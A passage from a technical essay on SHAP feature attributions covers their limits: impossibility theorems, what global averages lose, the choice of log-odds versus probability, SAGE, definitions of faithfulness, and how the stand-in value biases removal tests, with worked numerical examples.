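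The paper's own method, VARSHAP, also gave steadier results. It adds small random disturbances to the input and measures how much the variance of the output shrinks when one feature stays fixed, then averages over coalitions with Shapley's formula. This keeps the explanation close to the input, but the scores add up to the negative of the local variance, whereas SHAP values add up to the prediction's distance from the average. The scores also don't show the direction of a feature's effect, so in a linear model, features with coefficients of 3 and −3 receive the same score.

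SHAP did better in other tests. In a second case study, the outcome was $|x_1+x_2|$ and a third feature was irrelevant. Near the kink where the sum is zero, LIME gave the irrelevant feature a substantial share, while SHAP and VARSHAP gave it almost none. In rankings over three real datasets, two versions of VARSHAP tied for the best average rank, 3.39, and KernelSHAP with sampled reference data averaged 3.74. However, KernelSHAP ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and last or second to last on variants of the same three, so these rankings do not establish which method is more faithful.

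### Why this prediction and not the average

Gajewski and colleagues call SHAP's dependence on distant data an inherent flaw. A defender of SHAP can reply that this dependence follows from the question SHAP was built to answer. In Molnar's example of the flat, the task is to explain why the predicted price is below average, and *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Molnar's online textbook, calls that difference the "gain" that the features share. If the model starts to treat group C differently, the average changes, and so does the difference to be explained. An explanation that stayed the same would then be wrong about that difference.

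The answer to a question such as "Why is this patient's risk higher than average?" depends on the other patients. In an additive model, a SHAP value gives the feature's exact contribution to that difference, which is its effect at this input minus its average effect. But many people want to know what the model would predict if a feature changed, and a comparison with the average does not tell them that.

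In Molnar's example, a flat's ban on cats has a SHAP value of −€50,000. Suppose the model is additive, so that lifting the ban raises the predicted price by the same amount for every flat. The SHAP value is then minus that amount times the share of flats without a ban. If half of all flats ban cats, lifting the ban would raise the prediction by €100,000. If three quarters do, it would raise it by €200,000. The increase would be close to €50,000 only if bans were very rare. The same SHAP value is therefore consistent with different answers to the owner's question of how much lifting the ban would raise the predicted price. If the model also had interactions, the increase would depend on the flat's other features as well.

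Molnar's book lists among the limitations of SHAP that its values do not enable user actions and are not a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model that can stand in for the original. It is still very tempting to read them that way. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who uses feature contributions to judge how a patient would fare if someone acted on the highlighted feature. The doctor reasons from the SHAP value to the model's prediction for a patient with that feature changed, then from that prediction to the patient's actual health, and even a perfect model would justify only the second step.

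Comparing the prediction with the average also cannot distinguish the product from the sum in the earlier example. Both models predict 1 at (1, 1) and average 0, so the difference to explain is the same. SHAP divides it equally between the two features in both cases, which is correct by its own rules, even though the difference comes from two separate effects in the sum and a single joint effect in the product.

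### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem in these examples affects every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies local accuracy. It is linear, in the sense used here, if it treats the parts of an additive model separately, so that each feature's share depends only on that feature's part. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which accumulates a model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

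Suppose two models use the same single feature, which lies between −1 and 1 for 20 percent of the reference data, spread evenly around zero, and outside that range for the other 80 percent. Inside the range, one model returns the feature's value and the other returns its negative. Outside the range, both return −1. Each model then has a mean prediction of −0.8 and predicts 0 when the feature is 0. By completeness, the feature's SHAP value at that input is 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8 in both models. If both returned 1 outside the range instead, the SHAP value would be −0.8 in both. So neither the size nor the sign of a SHAP value indicates whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the prediction.

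Adding more features does not help. If the model is additive, then by linearity the other features' terms do not affect this feature's SHAP value, and the same construction works for each feature.

Suppose someone has to decide from the share alone whether the model is rising or falling. Any rule must treat the two models alike, because the share is 0.8 for both. If the rule outputs "rising" 70 percent of the time, it is right 70 percent of the time about the rising model and 30 percent of the time about the falling one. These rates add up to 100 percent, as they would for a coin toss. In this sense, complete and linear methods "can provably fail to improve on random guessing". Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several practical tasks, including working out how the model behaves near an input, detecting spurious features (those a model uses although it should not), and recourse,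 which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision.

The proof works only if the class of models includes functions that agree near the input and differ elsewhere. Neural networks meet this condition because they can represent functions made of many linear pieces. Some of the reference data must also lie outside the neighbourhood where the functions agree, because otherwise differences outside it could not shift the mean.

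Inference can succeed when these conditions don't hold. If a model is known to be linear and its features are independent, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut can be used in reverse. Dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean, provided that distance isn't zero, gives the coefficient, and so the effect of any change to the feature. The theorems also concern the worst case. They show that any rule for reading attributions will fail on some models in a rich class, but not how often it fails on the models people train in practice. An empirical study could still find that SHAP values predict the effects of changes well in a particular application.

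The theorems cover only methods that are both complete and linear, so they do not apply to VARSHAP, whose scores do not add up to the distance from the average. Bilodeau and colleagues emphasise a simpler remedy. Someone who has stated exactly what they want to know can often find out by running the model repeatedly. Two runs, at 0 and at 0.1, distinguish the rising model from the falling one. For the owner of the flat, one more run with the cat ban removed gives the new predicted price, and a few more would show whether the answer depends on the park.

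Günther and colleagues extended this line of work with a weaker requirement, that an explanation rule something out. Many models could have produced a given prediction. An explanation of that prediction is informative if, on some random sample of other inputs, it rules out predictions that those models could otherwise have made. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP fails even this test. Such a tree can give almost any input its own tiny region and prediction, and these regions need not touch any input that shares a feature value with the one being explained. The tree's predictions on a whole sample can therefore change while the SHAP values and the mean prediction stay the same.

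The same negative result holds for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers additive models exactly. A SHAP value gives only the height of a feature's curve at one point, relative to the curve's average, and a curve of unlimited complexity can take any shape between that point and the next. SHAP becomes informative if the trees have a known maximum depth, because a tree of depth $K$ can make at most $2^K$ different predictions. A SHAP chart can therefore support more conclusions if the tree is guaranteed to have, for example, no more than three levels. Günther and colleagues still consider SHAP a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

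Günther and colleagues prove that for trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values remain uninformative for any finite number of inputs, which includes any table of values used to compute a global average. Their strict standard counts only models that the explanations rule out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations together could make some models much less probable than others.

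## What is lost when local values are averaged

Global SHAP importance replaces each column of SHAP values with its average. Many different columns can have the same average, and a ranking based on averages can be wrong about every individual in the data.

Suppose a model adds three features, $a+b+c$. Feature $a$ is 2 or −2. In half the cases, $b$ is 3 or −3 and $c$ is 0. In the other half, $c$ is 3 or −3 and $b$ is 0. The signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so each feature averages zero and its SHAP value equals the feature's value.

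| Size of the SHAP value | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the cases | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| The other half | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean absolute value | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Feature $a$ ranks first globally, but it is not the largest contributor to any single prediction. It would therefore be wrong to tell any customer, based on the bar chart, that $a$ mattered most in their case.

Two methods can agree globally and still differ on individual predictions. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares a new method's global rankings with those of SHAP explainers on five datasets and finds average rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93, but cautions that this agreement does not make the local attributions equivalent.

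### Direction, frequency and size

The mean absolute value drops the sign of each SHAP value and combines how often a feature matters and how much it matters into one number. Suppose one person in a hundred has an abnormal test result that adds 10 to a risk score, while a second, independent feature adds 0.4 for half of all people. The test result has a SHAP value of 9.9 for the people who have it and −0.1 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is 0.198. The second feature has a SHAP value of 0.2 or −0.2 for everyone, so its mean absolute value is 0.2 and it ranks first. But for a person with the abnormal result, the test matters about fifty times as much as the second feature.

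Lundberg and colleagues, discussing their own mortality model, warn against confusing how large an effect is with how common it is. They write that features with low global importance can be "extremely important for specific individuals". They take the long right tails in their summary plot to mean that many kinds of out-of-range measurements can indicate early death, but few can indicate an unusually long life.

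SHAP's documentation for the *beeswarm plot*, also called the summary plot, says that the default order favours broad average impact over rare, large impacts. It suggests sorting by the maximum absolute value instead, which would put the test result first, with a maximum of 9.9 against 0.2. But each maximum depends on a single case, so one faulty record can determine the order.

Squaring the values before averaging also gives more weight to large effects. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) names the mean absolute value and the mean square as the two most common global summaries. In the example, the mean squares are 0.99 for the test result and 0.04 for the other feature. This is a ratio of about 25 to 1, although the mean absolute values are nearly equal and both summaries use the same model and SHAP values.

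Averaging SHAP values with their signs kept still loses information, because positive and negative values cancel. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) measured this loss in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. They trained classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the classifiers. Then, for 100 sentences, they switched off one feature at a time inside the language model and recorded the change in how likely the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful".

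Among the features active in a sentence, local SHAP values for a linear classifier had a rank correlation of 0.14 with the signed changes from switching features off, while averaged values had a correlation of −0.31. For a small neural network, the correlations were 0.09 and −0.44. Local values were therefore better at predicting the direction of a change, though still poor. They were not better at predicting its size, and for the neural network averaged values did better, at 0.37 against 0.08. Local values had looked better at first only because the comparison included inactive features, which have no effect when switched off.

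A further result suggests that averaging can lose the direction of a feature's effect even when the explained model has one. Each feature has a fixed weight in the linear classifier. These weights correlated at 0.41 with the effects of turning features up, while the averaged SHAP values correlated at −0.05. In a linear model, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature's mean value in the explained sentences and its mean value in the reference sentences. If the two sets are similar, that difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly chance.

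### Four summaries of the same values

The most direct study of the averaged ranking comes from a team that included Lundberg. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, call it "makeshift", since the designers of SHAP meant it for local explanations. They compared the mean absolute value with three other summaries of the same SHAP values:

- The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values. It picks out features that matter greatly for at least a few cases.
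- The typical range is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which leaves out the most extreme cases.
- The frequency in the top three is the fraction of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute SHAP values.

One model used 1994 US census data (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. A developer who saw only the usual chart of mean absolute values would have had little reason to check whether those losses were genuine or data errors.

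Capital gain shows the opposite problem. It ranked third by mean absolute value, so a developer might assume that it mattered for most people.

| Feature in the Adult model | Mean absolute SHAP value | Share of people for whom it is in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 0.73 | 20% |
| Hours worked per week | 0.43 | 34% |

Hours worked had a much lower average but was among the three strongest influences for far more people. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. The average is more useful for finding where most of the movement in the predictions comes from, and the frequency is more useful for finding what a typical applicant's explanation will contain.

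A second model predicted the risk of death using data from the same US health survey as Lundberg and colleagues. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. The white cell count therefore influenced predictions for a sizeable group of people, while a few outliers may explain the red cell count's large range. These results also depend on the cut-offs, and Okeson and colleagues acknowledge that the percentiles and the choice of three top features are arbitrary.

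*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) fits simpler regression models to the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For each feature, it reports the mean absolute SHAP value, the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, and the harmonic mean of its rank. The correlation recovers the direction of an effect, which the mean absolute value discards, if the effect mostly runs one way. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to high ranks, so a feature that ranks first in half of the cases and tenth in the rest has a harmonic mean rank of 1.8, compared with an ordinary average of 5.5.

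*CAS* (2026) presents a method that attributes causal effects instead of predictions, and it distinguishes two global summaries of a feature, which are how prominent it typically is in a local explanation and how much of the total effect across the population it accounts for. The same distinction applies to SHAP. In the example of the abnormal test result, the two features have almost equal totals, but converting each person's SHAP values into percentages of their combined size before averaging gives the test result 34 percent and the common feature 66 percent.

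### What developers did with the extra rankings

Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten machine-learning developers in the summer of 2020 to study how people use these charts. The developers came from fields such as medicine, finance and retail, and nine had used SHAP. All ten used the averaged ranking somewhere in their work, for example to check whether a model relied on sensible features or to explain it to colleagues, but they knew some of its weaknesses. One called the ranking of features "somewhat arbitrary", and some pointed out that the mean undervalues rare features with a large influence.

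Seven of the ten returned for a second interview of about an hour. Three, who regularly worked with medical data, saw the mortality model, and the other four saw the income model. Each participant first explored a notebook with the usual bar chart, a summary plot and a dependence plot for every feature. They described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist and how they would start debugging it. Then they did the same with a second notebook, which added bar charts for the three other summaries.

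Five of the seven participants looked for features whose rank changed from chart to chart and investigated the differences. One had listed capital gain among the most influential features, then noticed that it ranked lower in the frequency chart and traced the difference to outliers. Another examined diastolic blood pressure and found a group of patients with readings below 20, which are hardly realistic and probably reflect missing or mistyped values.

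The additional charts also made participants less sure of their earlier answers. One no longer knew which chart to trust, and another spoke of wider "confidence intervals" on each feature's importance. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this effect because they thought participants had been overconfident at first. The summary plots in the first notebook already showed the full distributions but had not raised the same doubts. The most common objection to the extra charts was the time they required, and one participant admitted that people under pressure in industry might easily skip them.

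Seven interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are. Everyone saw the single chart first, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same model a second time. The researchers also did not test whether the revised answers were more accurate, and developers can become less confident without becoming better informed. The capital gain and blood pressure cases are stronger evidence because participants found something specific in them.

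Three participants instead trusted features that ranked high in all four charts. This is a sensible guard against an average that depends on a few outliers. But the charts all summarise the same SHAP values, so they can agree even when those values are wrong.

### Importance for the output and importance for accuracy

Like the mean absolute value, the other summaries do not use the true outcomes, so they cannot show whether a feature helps the model predict well. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives the example of a boosted-tree model that had fitted noise in 20 random features. Mean SHAP values showed that the model used the features, but permutation importance on new data showed that none of them improved its predictions.

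Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, developed a Shapley-based measure of importance for accuracy. They describe the use of mean absolute SHAP values for global importance as heuristic. Their own method, SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, divides up the model's improvement in accuracy. It starts from a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions such as the squared error, and defines the worth of a coalition as the amount by which its features reduce the average loss:

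$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\mathbb{E}[f(X)],Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ is the true outcome and $f_S(X_S)$ is the average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The first term is the loss from always using the model's mean prediction. The Shapley formula divides the total improvement among the features as before. A feature gets a negative SAGE value if, on average, it makes the predictions worse.

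Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. The true outcome is $x_1$, but the model predicts $x_1+x_2$. The mean prediction is 0.

| Known features | Expected prediction | Mean squared error | Value of the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 2 | −1 |
| both | $x_1+x_2$ | 1 | 0 |

Adding $x_1$ raises the value by 1 and adding $x_2$ lowers it by 1, in either order, so their SAGE values are 1 and −1. These sum to zero because the full model is no more accurate than a constant prediction of 0. In ordinary SHAP, each feature's value is 1 or −1 in every case, so both have a global SHAP importance of 1 and would get equal bars in the bar chart, even though $x_1$ determines the outcome and $x_2$ is pure noise.

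SAGE also has local-global agreement. Covert and colleagues show that a SAGE value is the average of the SHAP values for the loss, rather than the prediction, in each case. In the example, these local values are both zero when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, the values are 2 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. The averages, 1 and −1, do not match any single case. Two global explanations can therefore each agree perfectly with their own local values and give opposite impressions of $x_2$, because one explains the prediction and the other explains the loss.

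Negative values help find faults. Covert and colleagues trained a model on a bank's marketing call data, then changed the unit of the call-length feature from minutes to seconds. The loss rose from 0.204 to 0.870, above the 0.361 from always predicting the overall success rate, and the feature's SAGE value revealed the source. They also found that estimating SAGE values directly takes 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than averaging local explanations of the loss.

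Their comparison of SAGE with other measures is less decisive. They retrained models on thousands of subsets of features and checked how well each measure's total importance for a subset correlated with the retrained model's performance. SAGE had the highest correlation on three of five datasets, but often by a tiny margin, such as 0.9937 against 0.9918 for permutation importance on the bank data. The test did not include mean absolute SHAP.

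*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that SAGE does not meet its own stated criterion of predictive power. Part of the difficulty is that several features may carry the same information. Under SAGE's original definition, two perfectly correlated features always get equal values, even if the model uses only one of them. That definition draws unknown features from their conditional distribution, but in practice SAGE uses marginal draws, as *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) notes. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) calls this version "marginal SAGE". Sarpong and Commey point out that a SAGE value is not automatically a rule for choosing features, and *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) treats the same decision for averaged SHAP values as a problem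 in its own right.

Some complaints about global SHAP importance confuse a feature's importance to the model's predictions with its importance to the real outcome. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) criticises SHAP for giving passenger ID a non-zero importance in a model of survival on the Titanic. The ID carries no real information about survival, but if the model's trees split on it, the predictions depend on it, and an importance of zero would misdescribe the model.

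The same paper multiplies each SHAP value by the true outcome before averaging, which removes the ID's importance on data left out of training. For the model $x_1+x_2$, this correction gives $x_1$ a value of 1 and $x_2$ a value of 0. The 0 reflects that $x_2$ is unrelated to the outcome, but unlike SAGE's value, it does not show that $x_2$ makes the predictions worse.

A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value can mislead when a feature has many categories. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) tests models that predict which fragments of tumour proteins will provoke an immune response. One feature is the gene name, which takes 173 values across only 199 fragments. A model can easily memorise such a feature, which then gets a high mean absolute SHAP value although it carries no reliable information. The ranking would mislead a biologist who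 read it as a list of promising genes, but it would help an engineer who was checking for memorisation.

### Log-odds, probability or decision

The choice of output can also change the global ranking of features. Suppose a lender's model calculates the log-odds that an applicant will fail to repay. One applicant in ten has defaulted before, which adds 10 to the log-odds. Debt is equally likely to be high, which adds 1, or low, which subtracts 1, regardless of past defaults. The lender rejects an applicant if the probability of default is at least 50 percent.

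| Output explained | Global SHAP importance of past default | Global SHAP importance of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.8 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Decision (1 = reject, 0 = accept) | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Past default ranks first on the log-odds scale and second on the other two, and each row of the table is correct for its own output. Without a past default, the predicted probability is 27 or 73 percent, depending on debt. A past default raises it to almost 100 percent, so most of the 10 points it adds to the log-odds have little further effect on the probability. Debt decides the outcome for the nine in ten applicants who have never defaulted.

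Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases for each of several settings with two independent, normally distributed features whose effects on the log-odds add up. In one setting, the features' contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1. The sign of a SHAP value differed between explanations of the log-odds and the probability in 6.5 percent of cases, and between explanations of the log-odds and the decision in 21.6 percent. The most important feature differed in 3.5 and 7.0 percent of cases, respectively.

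A feature's SHAP value can change sign between the log-odds and probability scales, even though a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. This happens because the average probability is generally not the probability at the average log-odds. Suppose the mean log-odds is positive and a feature is at its mean. On the log-odds scale, its SHAP value is zero. On the probability scale, decreases in log-odds from unknown features lower the probability more than equally large increases raise it, so uncertainty about the features lowers the average probability. Learning this feature's value removes some of that uncertainty, so the expected probability rises and the SHAP value is positive.

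In Kumar and Chandran's simulations, the global importances changed between log-odds and probability but kept their order. One feature was five times as important as the other in log-odds and 6.4 times as important in probability. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that the order changed in practice between two summary plots of the same model. Kumar and Chandran recommend choosing the output that matches the use: the decision for explaining why a bank accepts or rejects applicants, and the probability for estimating how many borrowers will default.

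### Adding direction and uncertainty to the ranking

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to restore some of the lost information in *φ-Table* without returning to hundreds of separate plots. Their method selects the features with the highest global SHAP importance and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from those features alone. The table lists each feature's SHAP importance beside its regression coefficient, with a confidence interval and a measure of how much the coefficient varies across resamples of the data. It also reports the regression's fidelity, which is the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces.

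Their example of a model of Californian house prices shows what the extra columns contribute:

| Feature | SHAP importance | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 |

Average occupancy ranks second by SHAP importance, but its interval includes zero and its coefficient was unstable under resampling, so the table labels its direction "ambiguous". Latitude ranks lower but has a clear negative direction. A bar chart of SHAP importance would show only that occupancy ranks above latitude.

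Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can have any importance and still show no overall direction. This happens when the feature is symmetric around zero and the model uses its square, because the best straight line through its effect is then flat. The effect is still regular, and a dependence plot would show it as a U-shaped curve, so "ambiguous" does not mean that the effect is uncertain. Interactions can also flatten the line.

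In a synthetic test with known effects, the method always recovered the signs of the features with linear effects. About 56 percent of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. On real data, the regression reproduced 98 percent of the variation in the output of a power-plant model but only 40 percent for a model of bicycle rentals, where the coefficients describe a minor part of what the model does.

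The confidence intervals treat the trained model and the selected features as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from retraining and from the SHAP ranking. Kim and colleagues also tested the method only on models that predict quantities. For classifiers, an analyst would again have to choose between log-odds and probability.

The direction column also lacks the shared basis with local explanations that made global SHAP attractive. The importances are averages of local SHAP values, but the coefficients come from a separate regression, and each one depends on which other features are in the table. A positive coefficient does not guarantee that high values of the feature have positive SHAP values, so a reader who combines the table with a local explanation may again find two correct numbers that appear to conflict.

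## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They name Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP among the works that sometimes conflate the two properties.

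### Properties that can hold without faithfulness

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows how a plausible explanation can be wrong. Its example is a network trained to recognise handwritten digits in images where the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer. The network was more than 99 percent accurate, and removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. An edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network at all, highlighted the digit, as most people would expect, so its picture looks like the better explanation. Expected gradients, an attribution method that averages over reference images from the training data, highlighted the corner that the network had learned to rely on.

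Local accuracy does not establish faithfulness either, as the equal-split method showed. Some researchers still use it as a faithfulness metric, but Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to satisfy it automatically pass.

On stability, Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment on guided backpropagation, a method that traces a network's output back to the pixels of an image. When the experimenters replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, the explanations looked much the same. An explanation that barely depends on the weights gives little information about what the model learned, even if it is stable. Sarpong and Commey list no published result of this check for KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP. SHAP values come from the model's outputs, so they should change when the outputs do, but passing the check would be only weak evidence of faithfulness.

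Explanations that help users make better decisions are not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

### The function, the computation and the data

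A model's "reasoning process" can mean its input-output function, which gives a prediction for every possible input, or its internal computation, how it arrives at that prediction. Suppose one program calculates $3x_1+x_2$ by multiplying and adding, while another looks up the answer in a table of the four possible inputs. Both have the same input-output function, so they have the same marginal SHAP values for the same reference distribution. The values may describe that function well, but a reader cannot tell from them which program uses the table.

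According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions, and marginal SHAP passes this test. The two programs show that the assumption fails if the explanation is meant to describe the internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. A perfect description of the input-output function would leave that gap open.

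A faithful explanation describes what the model does, even where the model is wrong about the data. Lundberg and colleagues simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship less linear, a linear model began to give weight to irrelevant features. A faithful explanation of that model has to include those weights. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness by comparing explanations with correct answers supplied by people.

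### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, divide faithfulness into two conditions. Both concern interventions, which are deliberate changes to the input or to something inside the model. The agreement condition is that the explanation's scores predict the effects of a specified set of interventions:

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi$$

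Here $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output, $\hat\Delta$ is the change predicted from the scores alone, and $\xi$ is the tolerated error. The validity condition is that the model's training covered the altered states. Otherwise, the observed change may only reflect how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs. The team is part of Guide Labs, which designed its own language model to meet both conditions, so the team has a stake in a strict standard.

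The tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg had recommended. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because any explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere. They suggested measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks or kinds of input. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness with a rank correlation, across sets of models with nearly equal accuracy. SHAP's average score was 0.626 for Californian house prices but 0.290 for wine quality. LIME scored 0.711 and 0.313, and random scores would get about zero.

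Whether SHAP meets the agreement condition depends on the intervention. In both the earlier sum, $(x_1+x_2)/2$, and the product, $x_1x_2$, each feature has a SHAP value of 0.5 at the input (1, 1). Suppose the intervention hides a feature by drawing its value from the reference distribution and averaging the outputs.

| Hidden features | Drop predicted from SHAP values | Actual drop in the sum | Actual drop in the product |
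|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions are exact for the sum, but for the product they are off by half a unit whenever only one feature is hidden. Sarpong and Commey describe infidelity as the mean squared difference between predicted and actual changes. With equal weight on the three interventions, infidelity is 0 for the sum and about 0.17 for the product.

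For marginal SHAP, predictions of this kind are exact for every additive model. For any model, local accuracy makes the prediction exact when all features are hidden. When only some features of a non-additive model are hidden, SHAP values are a compromise across coalitions. The regression behind KernelSHAP finds the scores that best predict the effects of hiding features, given its weights for the coalitions and the fixed total, but even these scores may predict poorly. In the product, each feature would need a score of 1 to predict the effect of hiding it alone. The two scores would then add up to 2, but hiding both features lowers the output by only 1.

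Madsen and colleagues count SHAP among the methods that fail the validity condition, because common replacements for missing text, such as random tokens, produce inputs unlike those in training. For tabular data, combining values from different rows produces inputs that could easily occur in the training data if the features are independent. If the features are correlated, marginal SHAP may produce a patient who has anaemia but a normal proportion of red blood cells.

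When features are correlated, conditional SHAP avoids the invalid patients that marginal SHAP can create, if it estimates the distribution well, but its scores can disagree with the effect of changing a feature. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, warns that a feature can then appear important even if the model does not use it. Changing that feature alone would not change the output, even if its score implied that it would.

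Validity matters to someone who wants to know what the model predicts for patients who might exist. It isn't needed for a description of the model's function over all inputs, which has to include the prediction the model returns for the impossible patient.

### Removal tests

There are no correct explanations of complex models to compare with, as Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, point out. Researchers therefore often change the input and watch the output. A typical deletion test has four steps:

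1. Rank the features by their scores in the explanation.
2. Replace the top feature with a stand-in value and run the model.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the output against the number of replaced features and measure the area under the curve.

An explanation scores better if the output falls faster. An insertion test instead starts with stand-in values for every feature and restores the real values in order of rank, so an explanation scores better if the output rises faster.

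The stand-in value can determine which method scores better. Suppose a model predicts $x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 10 and $x_2$ averages 0. For the input (11, 5), SHAP compares each feature with its average and gives values of 1 and 5, so $x_2$ ranks first. A method that compares each feature with zero gives scores of 11 and 5, so $x_1$ ranks first.

| Feature removed first | Output if the stand-in is the average | Output if the stand-in is zero |
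|---|---|---|
| $x_2$, as SHAP recommends | 11 | 11 |
| $x_1$, as the other method recommends | 15 | 5 |

Each method wins the test that uses its own stand-in, although both describe the model correctly relative to their own reference point.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for linear models. Integrated Gradients is among the methods with the best deletion scores when the stand-in is zero, but two methods that rely on the model's slopes score best when the test adds random noise instead. They also compared more than 15 explanation methods for an image classifier on over 2,000 images, and the deletion ranking changed substantially with the stand-in. Insertion rankings were steadier, but this was because about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, so the test favoured methods that quickly made the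 image look normal again.

*Explaining by Removing* shows the same circularity with Shapley values. It explains a digit classifier's loss on 100 images, using several ways to fill in missing pixels. One was a surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the classifier's predictions from incomplete images. The deletion tests also used several ways to fill in missing pixels. The table shows the scores of the Shapley-based explanations. Higher scores are better because removing important pixels should increase the loss.

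| How the explanation fills in pixels | Score if the test uses zeros | Score if the test uses the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 |
| Draws from the data, as in marginal SHAP | 6.80 | 1.45 |
| Surrogate | 4.44 | 3.15 |

The explanation that used zeros for missing features came first in one test and last in the other. Shapley values also did better in these tests than other ways of combining the effects of removal. *Explaining by Removing* attributes this to a second match between the method and the tests, which both cover feature sets of every size. A removal test can therefore favour SHAP because of how the test fills in missing features and samples feature sets.

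Some researchers remove the top-ranked features and retrain the model, so that it is tested on the same kind of incomplete inputs it was trained on. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than after removing random features. But this tests a new model, which may rely on different features from the original. Suppose the original model uses one of two identical features and ignores the other. After the first is removed, a retrained model can use the copy instead and lose no accuracy, even though the original depended entirely on the removed feature.

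### Known models and internal interventions

Another approach is to build a model whose dependence on its inputs is known, generate an explanation of it, and compare that explanation with the model's design. Researchers have to design the model and not just the data, because a trained model may not follow the rule that generated its data, as in the body mass index simulation.

*AttributionLab* (2023) used designed models to check the removal tests. The rankings from removal tests agreed much less with the rankings from the known design when the altered images were unlike those the model could handle. Designed models are usually simple, so a method that succeeds on them may fail on a large trained network. The design also does not always determine how much credit each feature deserves. In the OR function, both bits clearly matter at (1, 1), but the design does not determine that each should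 get 1/8.

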